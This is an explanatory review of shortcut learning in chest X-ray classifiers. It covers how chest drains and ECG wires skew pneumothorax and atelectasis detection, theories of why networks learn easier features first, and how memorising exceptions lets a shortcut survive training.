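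The clusters suggested that chest drains contributed to the performance gap between men and women. In the CheXpert images with drain labels, about half of both the men and the women with a pneumothorax had a drain. Among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men had a drain but only 14.7% of the women, so a network that relied on drains would raise more false alarms for men. The AUC differed significantly between the sexes in the original test data (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in men and women (p > 0.1). Drains probably account for much of the gap, though a smaller difference may remain, and the clusters also differed in patients' other diseases.

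For atelectasis, the clusters differed in how often ECG wires appeared. Olesen and colleagues checked 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters. Among patients with atelectasis, wires appeared in 99% of the images in the best cluster and 50% in the worst. Among patients without it, the figures were 10% and 95%. This pattern is consistent with the network treating wires as a sign of disease. The researchers suggest that wires also explain the difference between men and women for atelectasis, but they did not repeat the balancing test to check this.

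### Untreated patients in the training data

Unlike the source shortcut in many COVID-19 datasets, the drain shortcut has many exceptions. ChestX-ray14 has 5,302 images labelled as pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner found drains in 80% of a small sample of these, while the NEATX annotators found them in 49.5% of the men's images and 42.8% of the women's in their own sample. These rates suggest that roughly 1,100 to 2,900 of the 5,302 images have no drain.

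Some of those labels are wrong, but a network that relied only on drains would still make hundreds of errors on real, untreated cases during training, each adding to its loss. It could reduce that loss by learning what a collapsed lung looks like or by memorising the individual images, and the training error would not distinguish between the two. The drain studies did not vary the networks' capacity or report their errors on these exceptions in the training data, so they can't show which of the two happened.

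## Why the easier feature is learned first

The pneumothorax images without drains provide a training signal for recognising a collapsed lung, but much of that signal disappears early in training. Standard training most quickly changes the weights that reduce the average loss fastest. If a shortcut is easy to detect and appears in most images, these are the weights that respond to it. Once the network classifies most images correctly, which it can do without memorising anything, their loss is small and they contribute little to further learning.

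### The gradient for one image

A linear classifier can compute a score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for each image, where x₁ measures the core feature, x₂ measures the shortcut, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. It then converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that the image's label y is 1 rather than 0. The gradient, or slope, of the cross-entropy loss is p − y with respect to the score and (p − y)x_j with respect to weight w_j. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves each weight against its gradient, so each image contributes a change to w_j proportional to (y − p)x_j.

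How much a training image changes a feature's weight depends on how strongly the feature shows in the image and on how wrong the prediction still is. The error is y − p, where y is the label (1 for diseased) and p is the predicted probability of disease. For a diseased image, the error is 0.5 when the network is guessing and 0.01 when p has reached 0.99, so the image's effect on the weight falls to a fiftieth of what it was.

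Suppose the core feature is +1 in every diseased image and −1 in every healthy one. The shortcut is three times as strong, at +3 or −3, but it points to the correct label in only 90% of images. Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 everywhere. The average push on the core weight is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and on the shortcut weight it is 0.5 × 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.2. A single step at a learning rate of 0.5 raises the weights to 0.25 and 0.6, with these effects:

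| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct label, aligned images | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Probability given to the correct label, exceptions | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Average push on the core weight | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Average push on the shortcut weight | 1.20 | 0.06 |

The gradient on the core weight has fallen by almost two thirds, even though the core feature is right in every image and the shortcut is wrong in a tenth of them. Those exceptions now supply nearly half of the remaining gradient. In a dataset with no exceptions, such as the early COVID-19 collections, the gradient would keep shrinking towards zero.

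If the training data contained exceptions to the shortcut, this small model would eventually recover, because they would keep increasing the core weight until it exceeded the shortcut weight. A real network, however, has to build the core feature from pixels over many layers, and it can use many other details of the images to fit the exceptions. The main theories of shortcut learning differ in which of these two complications they emphasise.

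### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie on one side of the negative ones, but the boundary needs four if positives and negatives alternate in five bands.

Researchers built a dataset in which each example had 50 features, one simple and 49 banded, any one of which was enough to classify every example correctly. After training networks on it, they shuffled features between test examples to break the link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features together had no effect. When the researchers removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks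 reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they were able to learn the banded features.

DenseNet-121 and three other standard designs were trained on images that had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a photograph of a truck. All four relied only on the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone could reach 95.4% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. After a fixed number of training steps, the network's weights on a simple feature are larger than those on a three-band feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that the earlier experiments used partly artificial data because features had no rigorous general definition. It supplies one, with a proof for the same kind of network.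 Such measures are still hard to apply to X-rays, because nobody knows how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to detect a collapsed lung.

### Gradient starvation

A network can also learn a shortcut first because it is more common within a class than other features, even if it is no simpler. Once the network has learned the common feature, little gradient is left for learning the rarer one, an effect that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named "gradient starvation".

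Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea from how common a feature is to how strong it is. They define features as separate directions in which the training data can change the network's output, each with a strength s. If z₂* is the trained network's response to feature 2, then feature 1 starves feature 2 when

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

meaning that a stronger feature 1 leaves the network responding less to feature 2. They proved that this happens for two slightly coupled features when feature 1 is the stronger. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights.

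One experiment tested the idea on a version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that required a network to separate 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only the digits' shapes could score at most 75%. With standard training, the network scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. Adding a penalty on large output scores, which stops the network from becoming very confident, raised test accuracy to 68.4%.

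The penalised network still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only misleading colours, both networks scored 9.4%, but the penalised network was less confident, so the shapes could outweigh the colour once the digits were restored. This fits the theory that the main damage comes from failing to learn the core feature. However, the researchers tuned the methods on the test images, so the 68.4% is what the penalty can achieve under favourable conditions.

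### The preference for large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why a network fails to learn a more predictive feature later, or why it learns one simple feature rather than another. They also found that an assumption behind the starvation theory fails in a simple linear task where the model still relies on the shortcut.

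In that task, the core feature determines the label perfectly, while the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large as the core feature. The other 298 inputs are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes over the training data. The model classified about 90% of new examples correctly when the shortcut agreed with the label and 30% when it didn't.

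Puli and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the model's score, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The core feature alone needs a weight of 1 to do this. The shortcut is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1 for the aligned examples.

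The model can fit the exceptions using the noise. It can give the noise inputs weights proportional to Σ yᵢδᵢ, where the sum runs over the exceptions, yᵢ is the label (+1 or −1) and δᵢ is that example's noise. Each exception's margin then rises in proportion to the number of inputs d, because its own noise is part of the sum. For other examples, the noise terms mostly cancel, so their margins change only in proportion to √d. If there are few exceptions and many noise inputs, the shortcut and noise weights together are smaller than the core weight would have been.

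They proved that, with high probability, the shortcut then has more influence than the core feature if the shortcut is large enough, fewer than a tenth of the n training examples are exceptions, and the number of inputs, d, is at least a constant times k log(3n), where k is the number of exceptions. They stress that this does not require overparameterisation, and their model had only 300 weights for 1,000 examples. But the model does need enough capacity to fit the exceptions. The number of inputs the theorem requires depends mainly on the number of exceptions, which can be far smaller than the training set.

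Researchers tested the explanation by training networks with losses that discourage margins above a chosen size. On photographs of celebrities, where the label was hair colour and gender was the shortcut, these losses raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to between 79% and 83%. These are averages of two runs, and the standard deviation for ordinary training was 9.4 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

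The theory fits hair-colour classification better than chest X-ray classification because it assumes that the core feature determines the label. Many X-ray labels are wrong, and some patients with COVID-19 have normal-looking lungs, so a shortcut can contain information about the label that the lungs do not. Even the best possible predictor for the training hospital would use such a shortcut, so a model could come to rely on it even if gradient descent had no bias toward easier features.

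### The XOR proof

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved how a nonlinear network comes to rely on a shortcut during training. Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is positive when the first two numbers differ and negative when they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them to learn the rule. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ of examples, and the remaining numbers are noise.

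The researchers analysed ordinary training of the two-layer network, in which both layers are updated at once to reduce a cross-entropy loss. Every batch consists of new examples, so memorising earlier ones can't help the network.

At first, the weights on both features grow by a similar proportion at each step, but the shortcut starts ahead by a factor of about √d, which is 100 for 10,000 inputs. Later, the aligned examples have large margins and produce little gradient, because y − p shrinks as it did in the example with two weights, so the core feature almost stops growing. By the end, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on exceptions, even though there are about enough examples to learn the XOR rule if there were no shortcut.

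The shortcut's early lead holds for any fixed λ below one half, but the proof that it stays dominant requires λ, the share of exceptions, to be much smaller than 1/log d. λ must therefore shrink towards zero as the number of inputs, d, grows. This condition is much closer to the COVID-19 collections with one source per diagnosis than to the drain shortcut, which fails for at least a fifth of the pneumothorax images.

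For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified calculation for a single neuron. In the simulations, the network can eventually learn the XOR rule if there are enough exceptions, though it keeps the shortcut as well. In the calculation, the core feature grows at a rate of

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

once the shortcut has levelled off. This gives 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. Cutting the exceptions from 10% to 0.1% would thus make the core feature grow nearly 30 times more slowly, and a developer could easily stop training before the network had learned it.

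The proof does not cover deeper networks, inputs other than +1 and −1, or several shortcuts at once. It also leaves out repeated passes over the same data, which developers use to train medical classifiers and which allow a network to memorise the data.

### Early-learned features in chest X-rays

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier for the network than the core feature. They measure difficulty by prediction depth. At each layer, they classify an image using the labels of the 29 training images with the most similar internal features. The prediction depth is the first layer after which this classification no longer changes, so easy images have a low depth.

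They first tested this on pairs of pictures stacked one above the other, with the top picture as the shortcut and the bottom one as the core feature. The shortcut matched the label perfectly in every training set. They then blanked out the top picture and tested what a ResNet-18 had learned about the bottom one:

| Core feature (mean depth) | Shortcut (mean depth) | Accuracy without the shortcut |
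|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters marked with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

The correlation was equally strong in all six cases, so it can't explain the differences. In the last case, where the two depths were closest, the standard deviation over four runs was 20 points. Murali and colleagues found that the random starting weights affected which feature the network used.

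They then trained a DenseNet-121 to detect pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14. After one pass over the data, the prediction depths had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two hardly changed afterwards, while the third grew as the network learned the harder images. Heatmaps for the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects. The network's AUC was 0.94 for distinguishing pneumothorax patients with drains from healthy patients, and 0.74 for distinguishing those without drains from the same healthy patients. The mean prediction depth was 53 in a dataset where every pneumothorax patient had a drain, and 75 in one where none did.

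This is the most direct evidence that a network learns a medical shortcut early, but it is weaker than the evidence from the stacked-picture experiment. The researchers did not remove drains from the images or track the network's response to them during training. The images with and without drains show different patients, and the drain labels came from a network trained on another hospital's reports. An early peak shows only that some images are easy, and the heatmaps suggest a reason without confirming it.

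### Shortcuts in early and late layers

A feature that a network learns early in training need not be in its early layers. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added shortcuts to medical images, trained networks on these images, and then attached a probe to each of several layers. Each probe averaged the layer's output over the image and used a single layer of weights to predict the disease. They measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5.

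Diffuse shortcuts, such as added noise, appeared in the earlier layers, and localised ones, such as a small red square, appeared in the later layers. Because the researchers added the shortcuts themselves, they knew what each network could have used. But they trained the probes after the networks had finished training, so the results do not show which shortcut each network learned first.

Pedersen and colleagues applied the same method to shortcuts that occur naturally in X-rays. They kept the weights of MedCLIP's image network, a ResNet-50, fixed and trained 17 probes on its outputs, first to detect pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14. The probes' confidence stayed low through the first 13 of the network's 16 blocks of layers, then rose, mainly for patients with a pneumothorax. Among patients without one, confidence was higher for those with drains. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as the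 late pattern of a localised shortcut. But the measure doesn't distinguish confidence that a pneumothorax is present from confidence that it is absent, so the probes could also have been surer that the patients with drains had no pneumothorax.

The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than in the studies of DenseNet-121. But the gaps are probably not comparable. If both groups had been compared with the same healthy images, the overall AUC would be a weighted average of about 0.830, but the paper reports 0.839. The researchers therefore seem to have compared patients with drains to controls with drains, and patients without drains to controls without them. A drain can't help separate two groups that both have one, so the gap could be small even if the probe relied heavily on drains.

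Pedersen and colleagues also trained probes on PadChest, whose images came from two makes of scanner. For pneumothorax, confidence rose as early as the third block, as it would for a diffuse shortcut such as scanner noise. But the test set had only 82 positive images, four of them from one scanner, whose images also had an "R" marker in the corner. They conclude that they can't tell from the curves whether the shortcut was diffuse or localised. The drain labels also contained errors, and the researchers warn that a different network might give different results.

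The layer studies also differ on the depth at which drains appear. Murali's team linked them to layers 4 and 40 of a DenseNet-121, while Pedersen's team found signs of them only near the end of a ResNet-50. These results may not conflict, because the networks, their training and the measures all differed. But the depth at which a shortcut appears does not yet reliably indicate when the network learned it.

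### The same preference in small networks

Even a small network can learn the easier feature first. The example at the start of this section does so with two weights. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the shortcut dominates in a network with 10 neurons. DeGrave's COVID-19 detectors still failed on external images when the researchers replaced DenseNet-121 with logistic regression on fixed features.

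Shah and colleagues varied network size, though over a narrow range. They made the simple feature only 95% predictive, kept the banded features fully predictive, and trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units. All six networks relied on the simple feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, so the larger networks were no better at finding the fully predictive features.

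The networks' accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is higher than the simple feature alone allows. Since they had not learned the banded pattern, they must have memorised most of the examples that the simple feature could not classify correctly.

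## How memorising exceptions lets a shortcut survive training

A classifier that relies on chest drains misclassifies the untreated patients in its own training set. If it has no spare capacity, it can reduce the resulting loss only by giving more weight to the lung. A classifier with spare capacity can instead memorise the untreated patients individually. It then reaches zero training error while still using drains for everyone else.

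Memorising the exceptions does harm mainly because they then stop adding to the loss, so nothing pushes the network to learn what a collapsed lung looks like. The memorised details themselves hardly affect predictions for other patients. The capacity to overfit could therefore contribute to a failure that isn't classic overfitting.

### Larger models on CelebA and Waterbirds

The main evidence comes from photographs. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes on two datasets, each with a known shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the label was whether the person had blond hair, and the shortcut was gender. In Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, the label was whether the bird was a waterbird or a landbird, and the shortcut was the background,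 because most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land.

The label and the shortcut together divide each dataset into four groups. The smallest group is blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, and both groups are exceptions to the shortcut. The researchers judged each model by its worst-group error, the highest error rate among the four groups.

Their main experiments did not use standard training. They used a reweighted loss, which gives every group the same total influence:

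reweighted loss = average over training images of (1/p_g) × loss,

where p_g is the share of training images that belong to the image's group. A group with 1% of the images then counts as much as one with 70%. The method needs a group label for every training image.

The CelebA experiment used a small convolutional network, ResNet10, and varied its width from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds experiment fitted a logistic regression to random combinations of a fixed, pretrained network's outputs, varying the number of combinations from 1 to 10,000.

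| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Best small model, worst-group error in training | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Best small model, worst-group error on test images | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Models with zero training error, worst-group error on test images | over 60% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error, by contrast, fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have picked a large model. Not all later studies found larger models harmful, but the effect was large in these two experiments.

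The large models had their highest test error rates in the smallest groups, although they had classified every training image from those groups correctly. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising. They inferred it from the gap between training and test errors, and did not check how the networks fitted individual photographs. The small models' results show that it was possible to learn a pattern that works for all four groups. A large model could have learned the same pattern and memorised only the images that didn't fit it.

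### Why the small models needed reweighting

With standard training, worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and at about 44% on Waterbirds, regardless of model size. This limits what the experiments imply for medicine, where developers seldom have the group labels that reweighting requires.

A calculation with two features shows why a small model may keep the shortcut. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the core feature x follow a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1, written N(y, 1). The shortcut a is also +1 or −1 and equals y in 90% of images. A logistic regression on x and a has only two weights to adjust, so it can't memorise anything. Given enough images, standard training leads it to the true log-odds:

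score = 2x + a log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2x + 2.2a.

For a diseased image that is an exception, the shortcut subtracts 2.2 from the score, so the model classifies the image correctly only if x is above 1.1, which happens 46% of the time. Reweighting makes the shortcut match the label half the time, so the shortcut's weight falls to zero and the score becomes 2x.

| Training of the two-weight model | Error on aligned images | Error on exceptions | Average error |
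|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2% | 54% | 7% |
| Reweighted | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Standard training keeps the shortcut because the shortcut lowers the average error. A model without spare capacity therefore stops using a shortcut only if its errors on the exceptions raise the training loss enough, either because the exceptions are common or because the developer gives them extra weight. Sagawa's large models still relied on the shortcut when the exceptions had extra weight, so in these experiments spare capacity cancelled the benefit of reweighting.

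### The share of exceptions and the noise in each feature

Photographs of blond men may differ from those of blond women in more than gender, for example in how often the labels are wrong. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiment on artificial data to remove such differences. Each of the 3,000 training examples had 100 numbers that were noisy copies of the label and 100 that were noisy copies of the shortcut. By default, the shortcut matched the label in 90% of the examples, and the noise in the label copies had 100 times the variance of the noise in the shortcut copies.

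The results resembled those on photographs. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the shortcut numbers with uninformative noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so the larger models had done worse because of the shortcut.

They then varied the share of aligned examples and the relative noise of the two features. When aligned examples and exceptions were equally common, large models did better on the worst group than any small one. As the share of aligned examples rose, both small and large models got worse, but the large ones declined more.

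Reducing the noise in the shortcut numbers hardly affected the small models but made the large ones worse. Small models did better than large ones only when exceptions were rare and the shortcut numbers were no noisier than the core numbers.

### Counting the images a model must memorise

Sagawa and colleagues explain both effects by proposing that models tend to memorise as few examples as possible. A model that reaches zero training error has to memorise every image its rule gets wrong, so training should favour the rule with fewer errors.

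Take 3,000 training images, with the same core feature as before, N(y, 1), and a noiseless shortcut. The core feature points the wrong way when the noise outweighs the signal, which happens in about 16% of images. A model that uses only the core feature must memorise about 476 images, however many exceptions to the shortcut there are. A model that uses only the shortcut must memorise the exceptions:

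| Share of exceptions | Images to memorise with the shortcut | Images to memorise with the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 476 |
| 15% | 450 | 476 |
| 20% | 600 | 476 |

The shortcut makes fewer errors than the core feature at 10% exceptions and more at 20%. The two make the same number at about 16%.

Wrong labels can shift this balance in a medical dataset. Oakden-Rayner found many images labelled as pneumothorax with a drain present and a lung that no longer looked collapsed. A network that judged only the lung would have to memorise these images to fit them, but one that used the drain would not. Nobody has worked out the full comparison for drains, which would require a reliable count of the patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax label, and the error rate of the best rule that uses only the lung.

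### The minimum-norm argument

Counting images simplifies the mathematical argument, which concerns the size of the weights. Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear model whose input has one core number, one shortcut number and N further numbers of pure noise, different for every example. With enough noise numbers, the model can fit any labels. Logistic regression with a vanishing penalty on the weights then approaches a particular solution, apart from its overall scale:

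minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

This is the minimum-norm solution, which Puli and colleagues also used to explain the preference for large margins. Reweighting the groups doesn't change it, because the constraints already require the model to fit every example, whether or not its loss is multiplied by ten. If the conditions of the analysis hold, this explains why reweighting stopped working for the large models.

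To memorise example i, the model adds a multiple αᵢ of that example's noise to its weights, which hardly affects other examples when N is large. Each memorised example therefore increases ‖w‖² by about αᵢ²σ²_noise, where σ²_noise is the squared length of the noise.

A solution that uses only the shortcut can give it a fixed weight, which is enough for all the aligned examples, and then memorise the n_min exceptions. A solution that uses only the core feature must memorise a constant fraction of all n examples, because the core feature is noisy. For some constants γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃, the norms satisfy

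shortcut only: ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ n_min/σ²_noise

core feature only: ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ n/σ²_noise.

If n_min is a small enough fraction of n, the shortcut solution has the smaller norm. The full proof also rules out solutions that mix the two features, by showing that the minimum-norm solution memorises at most one in 200 of the aligned examples and that no solution can memorise so few without relying on the shortcut.

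The same reasoning refines the count of 300 against 476. An image whose features give it a margin of m, below 1, needs memorisation to supply the remaining 1 − m, at a price proportional to (1 − m)². If the shortcut has weight u and a share ε of the images are exceptions, the average price is

(1 − ε)(1 − u)² + ε(1 + u)².

This is smallest at u = 1 − 2ε, where it equals 4ε(1 − ε), or 0.36 at 10% exceptions and 0.64 at 20%. The minimum for the core feature, found numerically, is about 0.46. The order at 10% and 20% is the same as in the simple count, but it now reverses at about 13% exceptions.

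Mixing the two features gives a lower penalty than using either alone. When 10% of examples are exceptions, the mixture with the lowest average penalty, about 0.22, misclassifies roughly 57% of new exceptions. This is close to the error rate of about 55% that the large models reached in the simulation, which had almost the same settings.

### How extreme the theorem's conditions are

The theorem states that, with enough noise numbers, the minimum-norm solution has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. With no noise numbers at all, the reweighted model has a worst-group error below one quarter. The conditions for this contrast are severe:

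- At most one example in 2,001 is an exception, and there are at least 100 exceptions. The training set must therefore contain at least 200,100 examples, nearly twice as many as ChestX-ray14.
- The shortcut is almost noiseless. For a training set of that size, its standard deviation can be at most about 0.06, around a mean of +1 or −1.
- The core feature has a standard deviation of at least 1.
- The noise numbers must not be too strong, and there must be more than some threshold N₀, which the theorem does not specify.

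The drain shortcut, which fails for at least a fifth of the pneumothorax images, is far from meeting these conditions. The theorem proves that spare capacity can cause the harm, but gives little indication of how often it does. The simulation is better evidence of that, since the harm appeared there with 10% exceptions.

The contrast also depends on training the small model with reweighting. When one example in 2,001 is an exception, the two-weight model from the earlier calculation would get 99.7% of exceptions wrong under standard training, even though it memorises nothing.

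Sagawa and colleagues point out another limit of their analysis, which assumes that the model relies on the shortcut because it is less noisy than the core feature. A model might instead rely on a shortcut because the core feature is accurate but complicated. Work on simplicity bias suggests that this happens, but Sagawa and colleagues leave the role of model size in such cases to future research.

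### Throwing away aligned images

If the number of images to memorise determines which feature a large model uses, then removing aligned images should help the model use the core feature. Each removal reduces the memorisation needed with the core feature but leaves the number of exceptions to the shortcut unchanged. In the example with 300 exceptions, keeping only 300 of the 2,700 aligned images leaves 600 images. A model using the shortcut must still memorise 300 of them, while one using the core feature now has to memorise only about 95.

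Sagawa and colleagues tested this by randomly discarding images until every group was as small as the smallest one, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training images and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On this balanced data, larger models did better than smaller ones, both on average and in the worst group. On CelebA, a large model trained on the remaining images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small model, trained on all the images with reweighting, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

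This is the best support for the memorisation explanation. Reweighting and subsampling balance the groups equally well, so they should give similar results if only balance matters. If memorisation is the cause, only subsampling should help a large model. But subsampling is hard to use in medicine, because a balanced training set will be tiny if only a few dozen patients are exceptions, and someone has to label the shortcut to find those patients.

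A strong penalty on the weights also limits capacity, because it prevents a large model from reaching zero training error. Such a penalty lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models but raised their average error. It did not fix the high worst-group error under standard training. Even with the penalty, small models were still the best on CelebA, though larger ones did better on Waterbirds.

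### Training with and without details to memorise

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested the role of memorisation by changing the data instead of the model. They used standard training on an artificial task, with and without extra inputs of random noise that differed for every example. In this task, the core feature predicts the label, and the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time but is five times as strong as the core feature.

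Without the noise, the model learned the shortcut first, but the exceptions then made it shift to relying on the core feature. By the end, it classified new examples correctly whether or not they fit the shortcut.

With the noise, training began in the same way, but the model then used the noise to fit the exceptions. Its training loss fell to zero, and it never shifted to the core feature. It misclassified new exceptions.

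The run without noise seems to conflict with Sagawa's finding that small models also do badly under standard training, but in that run the core feature is reliable enough for the model to remove nearly all its errors by switching to it. In the two-weight calculation, the core feature is wrong for 16% of images, so the shortcut still adds information and the model keeps it. Disease labels taken from radiologists' reports are much closer to the noisy case, so preventing memorisation would probably not be enough to remove the shortcut.

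Bayat and colleagues also proved a theorem for a linear model trained with or without example-specific noise. As the training set grows and the penalty on the weights slowly vanishes, the model classifies every training example correctly in both cases. Without the noise, its accuracy on new examples approaches 100%. With the noise and a strong enough shortcut, the probability that its prediction for a new example matches the shortcut approaches 1.

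The shortcut has to agree with the label in only 50.1% of training examples, far less than Sagawa's theorem requires. However, the shortcut's strength must grow with the amount of noise, and the proof assumes the core feature is free of error.

The theorem's condition on the number of noise inputs, d, also looks too weak. It requires d to be much larger than log n, where n is the number of examples. But the last step of the proof relies on the theorem by Puli and colleagues, which requires d to be larger than the number of exceptions. The exceptions here are a fixed share of n, so log n noise inputs would be far too few to memorise them.

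### Memorisation scores and memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues looked for memorisation in a real network by estimating the self-influence of each Waterbirds image. Self-influence is the probability the network gives to the image's correct label, minus the probability it would give if the image were left out of training. High self-influence means the network gets the image right largely because it trained on that image. After standard training, the exceptions had higher self-influence than the aligned images.

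This fits the argument but doesn't prove it. Any rare kind of image tends to have high self-influence, because few other training images resemble it. The scores show where the network memorises, but not whether it would have learned the birds better if it had been unable to memorise.

They also designed a method, memorisation-aware training, that removes some of the reward for relearning the shortcut. It first trains two networks on random halves of the data, so that every image has a prediction from a network that never trained on it. The final network then trains on the loss

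cross-entropy(softmax(f(x) + log p(x)), y),

where f(x) is the network's scores for the possible labels, p(x) is an adjusted version of the held-out prediction, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the held-out prediction is already right, as it usually is for an aligned image, the loss is small from the start and the network gains little from the shortcut. If it is wrong, the network must produce a much higher score for the correct label to make up for it.

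The worst-group accuracies below are for models trained and selected without any group labels. MultiNLI and CivilComments are collections of text.

| | Standard training | Memorisation-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 68.1% |

On Waterbirds, the method also lowered the self-influence scores and made them similar for exceptions and aligned images. But the gain in accuracy is hard to credit to reduced memorisation alone. An older method, XRM, uses the same held-out mistakes to guess which examples are exceptions, then gives extra weight to the worst group. It did about as well on three of the datasets and better on CivilComments, at 72.2%. The gain may come from the information about which examples are exceptions.

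Memorisation can also be harmless. In another artificial task, Bayat and colleagues trained a model to fit a curve through points with random errors. When the example-specific inputs were faint, the model learned the true curve and used those inputs only to fit the errors. When they were stronger, the model relied on them and learned the curve only partly. Zero training error on ChestX-ray14 would therefore not prove that a network had used a shortcut, since even one that had learned the diseases well would have to memorise many wrong labels to reach it.

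### How a model ties a label to an irrelevant detail

Bombari and Mondelli (2024) analysed memorisation in more detail in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*. Their "spurious features", such as a border of random noise around a single photograph, have no correlation with the label, so they are details a model can memorise rather than shortcuts.

After training a model on photographs with such borders, the researchers blacked out each photograph and gave the model only its border. If the model predicted the label better than chance, it had memorised the link between the border and the label.

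For models that are linear in a fixed set of features and fit their training data exactly, they derived a formula for the output on the border of training image 1:

output = output without image 1 + γ × (label − prediction for image 1 without image 1).

Here "without image 1" means the same model trained on all the other images. The factor γ measures how similar the model's features for the border alone are to its features for the whole image. They proved that γ settles at a value above zero for two standard kinds of model, and that it depends on how much of the image the border takes up and on the model's design.

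The formula implies that the worse a model's prediction for an image would have been without training on it, the more strongly the model memorises that image. In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, adding training images raised test accuracy and reduced memorisation of borders. The same happened with convolutional networks, which the theorems don't cover.

When a model relies on a shortcut, the images it predicts worst when they are left out of training are the exceptions. If the formula carries over to such a model, the model should memorise mainly the exceptions, much as the self-influence scores suggest. Bombari and Mondelli did not prove this, and they mention label-correlated features only as a possible extension.

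### What a chest X-ray offers to memorise

The artificial tasks include random noise that a model can memorise. In a chest X-ray, a model could memorise the patient's anatomy instead. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification* (2022), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues trained networks on ChestX-ray14 to recognise whether two images show the same person. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.994 on patients who were not in the training data.

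The researchers also used a network to search the test set of 25,596 images for the closest match to a given X-ray. The match came from the same patient in 99.6% of cases, and in 97.6% when they reduced the images from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224, a common input size for disease classifiers. On images from CheXpert, the figure was 94.4%.

The network still recognised patients as they aged and their illnesses changed, matching 97% of image pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. It did equally well on a small set of images without tubes, clips or other foreign objects, so it did not depend on them. Heatmaps mostly highlighted the ribs and the outline of the lungs. Packhäuser and colleagues suspect that noise patterns linked to individual patients may also have helped, perhaps from the way the hospital anonymised its images.

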